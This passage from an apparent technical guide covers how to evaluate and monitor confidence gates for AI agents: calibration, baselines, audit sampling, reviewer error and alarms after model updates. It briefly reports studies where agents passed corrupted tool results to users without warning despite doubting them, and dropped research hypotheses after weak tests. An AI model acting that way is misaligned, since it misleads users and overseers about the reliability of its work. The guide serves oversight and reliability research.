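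A gate must also account for the share of the agent's hypotheses that are true. If 10 of 100 are true, a system with 60% power and a 10% error rate will accept 6 true hypotheses and 9 false ones, so an accepted hypothesis has a 40% chance of being true. If half are true, that chance rises to 86%. The harness should therefore treat the final product of e-values as a raw score and calibrate it on hypotheses that laboratories have already tested.

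### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist has a different problem, which is to choose among many hypotheses that nobody has tested. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and revise the better ones. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in simulated debates and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. In the standard formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

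1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning the comparison, which is not a 76% chance of being true.

Over 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on them. On 15 difficult goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than those of other models. These ratings came from the system's own tournament, so they show that its hypotheses scored better with its own judge, but not that more of them were true. Blinded experts provided some independent support, rating Co-Scientist's hypotheses highest for novelty and impact on 11 goals. But novelty is a poor guide to truth because a surprising hypothesis is often less likely to be right.

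Laboratory tests are better evidence. Co-Scientist proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia that killed cancer cells in culture, and targets for treating liver fibrosis that showed promise in lab-grown liver tissue. It also proposed an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria, which matched an unpublished discovery. Experts took part in all three projects and helped select the drug candidates, so these successes do not show how well the ranking works on its own. A builder can measure that by recording ratings before the experiments and fitting them to the results. The fit should use the winning proposals, as it should whenever an agent chooses the highest score.

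### Giving up too early

An agent can also reject a good hypothesis after a weak test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and access to GPUs. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original papers' authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both.

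The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. Both agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One had planned to explore with three methods for at least 36 hours, but stopped after five hours, having used only one. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

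The harness can prevent some of this by calculating how much a negative result should count. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, and a test would detect a real effect 30% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 24%.

If the test could detect a real effect 90% of the time, the same negative result would lower the chance that the effect is real to 4%. A harness can therefore keep a line of research open until a sufficiently powerful test has found no effect. In the laboratory, it should also require a positive control, such as a drug already known to slow the tumour, because an experiment that misses a known effect could easily miss a new one too.

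The agents also handled criticism badly. In 15 rounds, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. A harness could instead reopen earlier hypotheses when a reviewer repeats a fundamental objection and money remains. But it is unclear how far to trust such a reviewer, because one that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate on these two papers.

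Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw almost all the same failures.

### Dividing a laboratory budget

The simplest way to choose experiments is to run those most likely to succeed, but this can miss experiments that would improve later choices. Suppose a laboratory can afford ten experiments and wants to find as many working drugs as possible. Ten of its candidates are unrelated, and each has a 30% chance of working. Another ten all block the same protein, which the tumour has a 40% chance of needing. If the tumour needs it, each of these drugs has a 70% chance of working, and otherwise none will work. Each therefore has a 28% chance at the start.

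| Plan | Expected number of working drugs |
|---|---|
| Test the ten unrelated drugs | 3.0 |
| Test the ten protein blockers | 2.8 |
| Test one protein blocker, then nine more if it works or nine unrelated drugs if it fails | 4.0 |
| Test whether the tumour needs the protein, then nine drugs from the better group | 4.1 |

The last plan uses its first experiment for a test that cannot find a drug. If the tumour needs the protein, the nine remaining experiments find 6.3 working drugs on average, and if not, they find 2.7. The overall average is 0.4 × 6.3 + 0.6 × 2.7 = 4.1. If the agent ranked experiments by chance of success, it would test the unrelated drugs first and never learn about the protein. The third plan does almost as well as the last because its first experiment can both find a working drug and give evidence about the protein, so a laboratory should look for such experiments first.

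The informative test is less valuable when it is unreliable or when little budget remains to use the result. If it gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, the last plan would find 3.5 drugs. With a budget for only two experiments, testing two unrelated drugs would find 0.60 on average, compared with 0.46 for testing the protein and then one drug. The test also helps only if the laboratory can run the experiments in sequence. If it must start all ten at once, the protein result arrives too late to affect which drugs it tests.

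These plans depend on the agent's probabilities, which the harness can check only if some experiments test hypotheses it would normally reject. The laboratory could reserve one experiment in ten for rejected hypotheses chosen at random. If the harness gives each of these a 5% chance and 4 of the first 20 succeed, its estimates are almost certainly too low, because that many would succeed less than 2% of the time if the estimates were right. In the example, using one experiment this way reduces the expected number of working drugs by about 0.4.

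## Testing the whole harness and watching it in use

A harness with a perfectly calibrated score can still make the same decisions as a rule that uses no score. With the earlier figures for a market-research agent ($10 gained from a right claim, $40 lost from a wrong one and $4 for an error-free review), the harness releases claims above 90%, reviews those from 40% to 90% and drops the rest. Suppose the agent gives half its claims an 85% chance of being right and the other half 75%, and both probabilities are correct. The harness then reviews every claim, as it would have done without the score. To show that a harness works, the builder has to compare its decisions with those of simpler rules at equal cost.

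### Rules the harness should beat

Suppose an agent makes 200 test claims, of which 160 are right.

| Calibrated probability | Claims | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 |
| 85% | 60 | 51 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 |
| 45% | 20 | 9 |

The gate releases the 80 claims at 95% and sends the other 120 to review. The payoffs below are net of the reviewer's fees.

| Rule | Released unchecked | Selective risk | Review fees | Payoff |
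|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | 200 | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Always review | 0 | None released | $800 | $800 |
| Constant probability of 80% | 0 | None released | $800 | $800 |
| Random gate with the same coverage | 80 | 20% | $480 | $480 |
| Gate using the scores | 80 | 5% | $480 | $960 |

The constant probability is the agent's overall success rate, and with it the cost rule sends every claim to review. The random gate releases as many claims as the real gate but picks them by chance, so the $480 difference comes entirely from choosing the right claims to release. This baseline is easy to forget, but in the earlier test of handing household-task steps to a larger model, handing over randomly chosen steps produced most of the gain.

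The builder also needs to run the same model without the gate, because a gate can change the agent's work as well as the decision whether to act on it. One gate's extra rounds, for example, lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. For an equal comparison, the ungated agent should get the same resources the gate uses, perhaps as extra searches.

Many agents' confidence scores would be no better than chance for deciding which runs to accept. In the Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for their confidence after each task. On τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, keeping only the most confident runs was no better than keeping random ones for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. That result comes from only 26 tasks, so a small advantage would be hard to detect. On GAIA's general assistant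 tasks, most models had a modest advantage over chance.

### Comparing two gates at equal coverage

A gate can lower its selective risk by releasing almost no claims, so two gates should be compared at the same coverage. Suppose gate A is the one above and gate B scores the same 200 claims differently.

| Coverage | Gate A, wrong claims released | Gate B, wrong claims released | Random gate |
|---|---|---|---|
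| 40% | 4 of 80 (5%) | 9 of 80 (11%) | 20% |
| 70% | 13 of 140 (9%) | 16 of 140 (11%) | 20% |
| 90% | 29 of 180 (16%) | 23 of 180 (13%) | 20% |
| 100% | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20% |

Gate A is better at finding the safest claims and gate B at finding the worst, so which one earns more depends on the cost of a wrong claim. At $40 per wrong claim, gate B has no group of claims safe enough to release, so it reviews 180, drops 20 and earns $850, compared with $960 for gate A. At $10 per wrong claim, gate B can release 180 claims and earns $1,340, compared with $1,230 for gate A. A builder who sets this cost after seeing the table can choose a figure that favors either gate.

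### Running the evaluation

The builder should therefore start by writing down what counts as right, the costs, the thresholds and the smallest gain that would justify using the harness. The builder should then split the data into fitting and test sets, keeping each report whole because its claims share sources and mistakes. Only the fitting data should be used to choose prompts, fit the calibrator and set thresholds, and the final harness should be run on the test data only once. For forecasts, the safest test questions are ones that open after the builder has frozen the harness, which also prevents backtest leakage.

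Every harness in the comparison should then receive the same cases, with the same tools and search dates. The experts who label the outputs should not know which harness produced them or whether the gate released them.

Some tests should also include planted faults. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the results that agents received from web searches, sub-agents and code. Agents often adopted the false content, even when they had answered correctly without the tool. Some questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it to the user without a warning. The builder should report results from tests with planted faults separately, because the error rate in those tests does not measure how often tools fail in normal use.

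The results should include coverage, selective risk, payoff, running cost and delay for each harness. Delay alone can determine which harness to use. If the reviewer takes two days, a gate that sends even one claim per report to review makes an hour-long job take two days.

### A paired comparison

Suppose the 200 claims came from eight reports of 25 claims each. The table compares gate A with reviewing everything.

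| Report | Released unchecked | Wrong among them | Payoff, always review | Payoff, gate A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 | $140 | $196 | +$56 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | $130 | $182 | +$52 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | $120 | $128 | +$8 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | $110 | $154 | +$44 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | $100 | $140 | +$40 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | $80 | $72 | −$8 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | $70 | $98 | +$28 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | $50 | −$10 | −$60 |
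| Mean | 10 | 0.5 | $100 | $120 | +$20 |

Releasing a right claim saves the $4 fee, and releasing a wrong one costs $36 more than reviewing it. Across the eight reports, the differences have a standard deviation of $39, so the standard error of their mean is $39/√8, or about $14. The 95% interval for the mean runs from −$13 to $53. The gate may well be better, but this test does not establish it.

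If the builder treated the 200 claims as independent, they would get an interval of about $0.50 to $39.50 and wrongly report a significant gain. The wrong claims were spread unevenly, and half of those released came from report 8.

Pairing still helps a great deal because some reports are easier than others under either rule, and subtracting one rule's payoff from the other's on each report removes most of that variation. If each rule had run on a different set of eight reports, the standard error would have been about $26, and matching the paired test's precision would have taken three and a half times as many reports. Even with pairing, the builder would need a little over 30 reports for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $20.

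### How many labels a low error rate takes

If 100 released outputs contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 3%. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper bound is the r at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. The table gives the number of labelled cases needed to support other bounds.

| Errors found | To show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
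|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

All of these must be outputs the gate would release, because labels on rejected outputs do not measure selective risk. They must also be independent. If 300 claims come from 15 reports and errors within a report have a correlation of 0.1, each report's 20 claims are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about seven, independent ones. The 300 claims are then equivalent to about 103 independent ones, and the bound is 3% again. It is better to label one claim from each of many reports.

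If each label takes an expert a day, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 14 months of one person's working time. A month's work produces 20 labels, and if they reveal no errors, they show only that the error rate is below about 14%. Prediction-powered inference can save some labels, but the model judge in the earlier example would have saved at most 30%, and the usual margins of error are unreliable when errors are this rare. The experts' mistakes also limit what the test can show, because if they wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs, a flawless harness will appear to have a 2% error rate.

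For most work of this kind, a builder cannot show a 1% error rate before release. The practical alternative is to approve the harness only for actions where a 10% error rate is tolerable, such as adding claims to a draft, and build up its track record in use.

### What agent reliability studies add

A single test run also hides how much an agent varies. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability with twelve metrics in four groups:

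- Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order and consume similar resources.
- Robustness is the share of accuracy that remains after tool failures, changes in data formats or rewording of the instructions.
- Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

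The consistency of outcomes is (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)², where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each task scores about 0.04 over many runs. The first agent is much easier to work with, since the builder can learn which tasks to withhold from it. The study used only five runs per task, which raises the second agent's expected score to about 0.23 by chance. Inconsistent agents therefore look more consistent than they are.

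The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released over about two years, up to May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA when the researchers reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Better discrimination would have helped a gate more, since recalibration cannot provide it.

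Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks used in the study. Removing those tasks made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that is confidently right appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested one harness on each of two benchmarks, so their results may not carry over to other harnesses. None of their runs passed through a gate. A builder can test a gated harness the same way, by running it five times on each case and counting how often the gate takes the same action. If the gate releases a claim in two runs and sends it to review in three, the decision depends partly on chance.

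### Whether people use displayed confidence well

When a harness prints "70%" beside a claim, the reader makes the final decision. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each reasoning step, or shading on doubtful words. Participants could also open links or search the web.

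None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without them and 62% to 65% with them. Shading raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. Showing figures for each step made people check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

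That is a warning for reports that print a probability beside each claim, since of these displays, the figures for steps are the most similar to that format. But the researchers deliberately used ordinary model scores, which are often overconfident, so well-calibrated probabilities might have helped more.

People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated score if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and were told the answer each time. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant low accuracy, 44% of people never learned to use it. The AI's scores in that study separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, unlike agents' scores. A client who reads one report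 a month and rarely learns which claims were wrong would have little chance to adjust.

Experts also struggle with confidence scores from several agents at once. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked in teams with 16 AI agents. The teams answered 82% of questions correctly after seeing two agents' suggestions, up from 43% before. But when they relied on the confidence scores to decide, they were right only 52% of the time. In one case, an agent with 93% confidence was wrong and one with 87% was right. The 52% is a rough figure because confidence guided only about 2% of decisions, but it still makes sense to put every agent's score on one calibrated scale before showing it to anyone.

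Reviewers inside the harness have similar problems. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested ways of presenting a web-browsing agent's work to the people checking it. Their new interface helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and participants were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Longer explanations may make this worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 301 people, longer explanations raised confidence in a model's answers without helping anyone tell right from wrong.

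A builder should therefore measure reviewers' error rates with the real display, on claims that experts have already settled. Hiding the confidence from a random half of the reviewers shows whether seeing it helps. If the reviewers who see it approve more of the right claims but also more of the wrong ones, the display has only made them more trusting.

### What escalated cases hide

Once the harness is in use, the easiest labels to get come from the claims it sends to review, but they give no direct evidence about the claims it releases. Suppose the harness from the first example handles 1,000 claims a month, and the agent's provider then updates the model.

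| | Released unchecked | Sent to review | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per month | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Right before the update | 380 (95%) | 420 (70%) | 800 (80%) |
| Right after the update | 320 (80%) | 420 (70%) | 740 (74%) |

A builder who has labels only from review sees 70% accuracy in both months. Before the update, that figure is 10 points below the agent's overall accuracy. After the update, it does not show that selective risk has risen from 5% to 20%. The released claims earned $3,000 a month before the update and now earn nothing, although reviewing them would earn $1,600. Refitting the calibrator on the reviewed claims would not reveal the problem, because none of them scored above 90%.

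The remedy is the random audit described earlier, which has to include released claims. Suppose experts check 20 of the 400 each month, and four or more errors trigger an alarm. At the old risk of 5%, the alarm would go off by chance in about 1.6% of months. At the new risk of 20%, it would have a 59% chance of going off in the first month and an 83% chance of going off within two months. At $4 per check, the audit costs $80 a month.

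To estimate overall accuracy, the builder weights each audited claim by the number of claims it represents. If 16 of the 20 audited claims are right, they represent 320 of the 400 released claims. Adding the 420 right claims from review gives 740 of 1,000, the correct figure. Dropped claims also need a random audit, as rejected hypotheses did in the laboratory.

### Delayed outcomes and changes of model

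Scoring forecasts before they are all due can also mislead. A question about whether something will happen by the end of the year can settle early only as Yes. Suppose an agent correctly gives 100 such events a 30% chance each, and those that happen are spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about 15 questions will have settled, all as Yes, and the agent will look severely underconfident. The builder should group forecasts by the dates they were made and due, and score each group only when all its questions are due.

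A new model can run in parallel until there are enough labels to recalibrate it. During that time, the gate records what it would have done, and people review every output. Providers sometimes change models without notice, so it also helps to rerun a fixed set of cases regularly and look for shifts in the scores. If the gate can stop a run early, the log should include the probability at every checkpoint so that the builder can recompute Lin and colleagues' TC-ECE at each stage.

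The builder should decide in advance what happens when the alarm goes off. A simple rule is to suspend irreversible actions immediately, and to send every claim to review until a new audit supports the old bound. In the example, a false alarm would cost about $800 in lost savings for each month of full review, half of what the undetected fault costs.

The quiz players show why this should not depend on someone's judgement at the time. Teams could mute an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but Gor and colleagues found that 73% of muting decisions came later than the best moment. Some delay was unavoidable, because the best moment was identified with perfect foresight, while teams had to see errors before they could react. But when teams muted too early, it was by almost ten questions on average, half the length of a game. Fixing a threshold beforehand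 would at least make the rate of false alarms known.

### A checklist for approval

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents, because an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but a poor choice to run unattended. Whoever approves a harness can therefore allow it for drafts but not for work that reaches a client unchecked.

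| Ask the builder for | Refuse unchecked release if |
|---|---|
| The definition of "right", the costs and the thresholds, with dates | The builder set them after seeing the test results |
| The source of the labels | Only a model judge has checked the outputs |
| The test cases | The builder also used them to tune the harness |
| Payoffs for the harness and every baseline on the same cases | A simpler rule does as well, or the interval includes a loss the client could not bear |
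| The upper bound on selective risk, allowing for related cases | It exceeds what the action can tolerate |
| Separate results for forecasts, factual claims and interpretations | One average covers all of them |
| The list of irreversible actions | The harness can take any of them without a person, and no record supports the required error rate |
| Reviewers' error rates, measured with the real display | The builder assumed that reviewers catch everything |
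| The audit plan | It covers only escalated cases |
| The rule for lowering autonomy, and the person responsible | Nobody has the authority to switch the harness to full review |
| The model version behind the calibration | The harness now runs on a different one |
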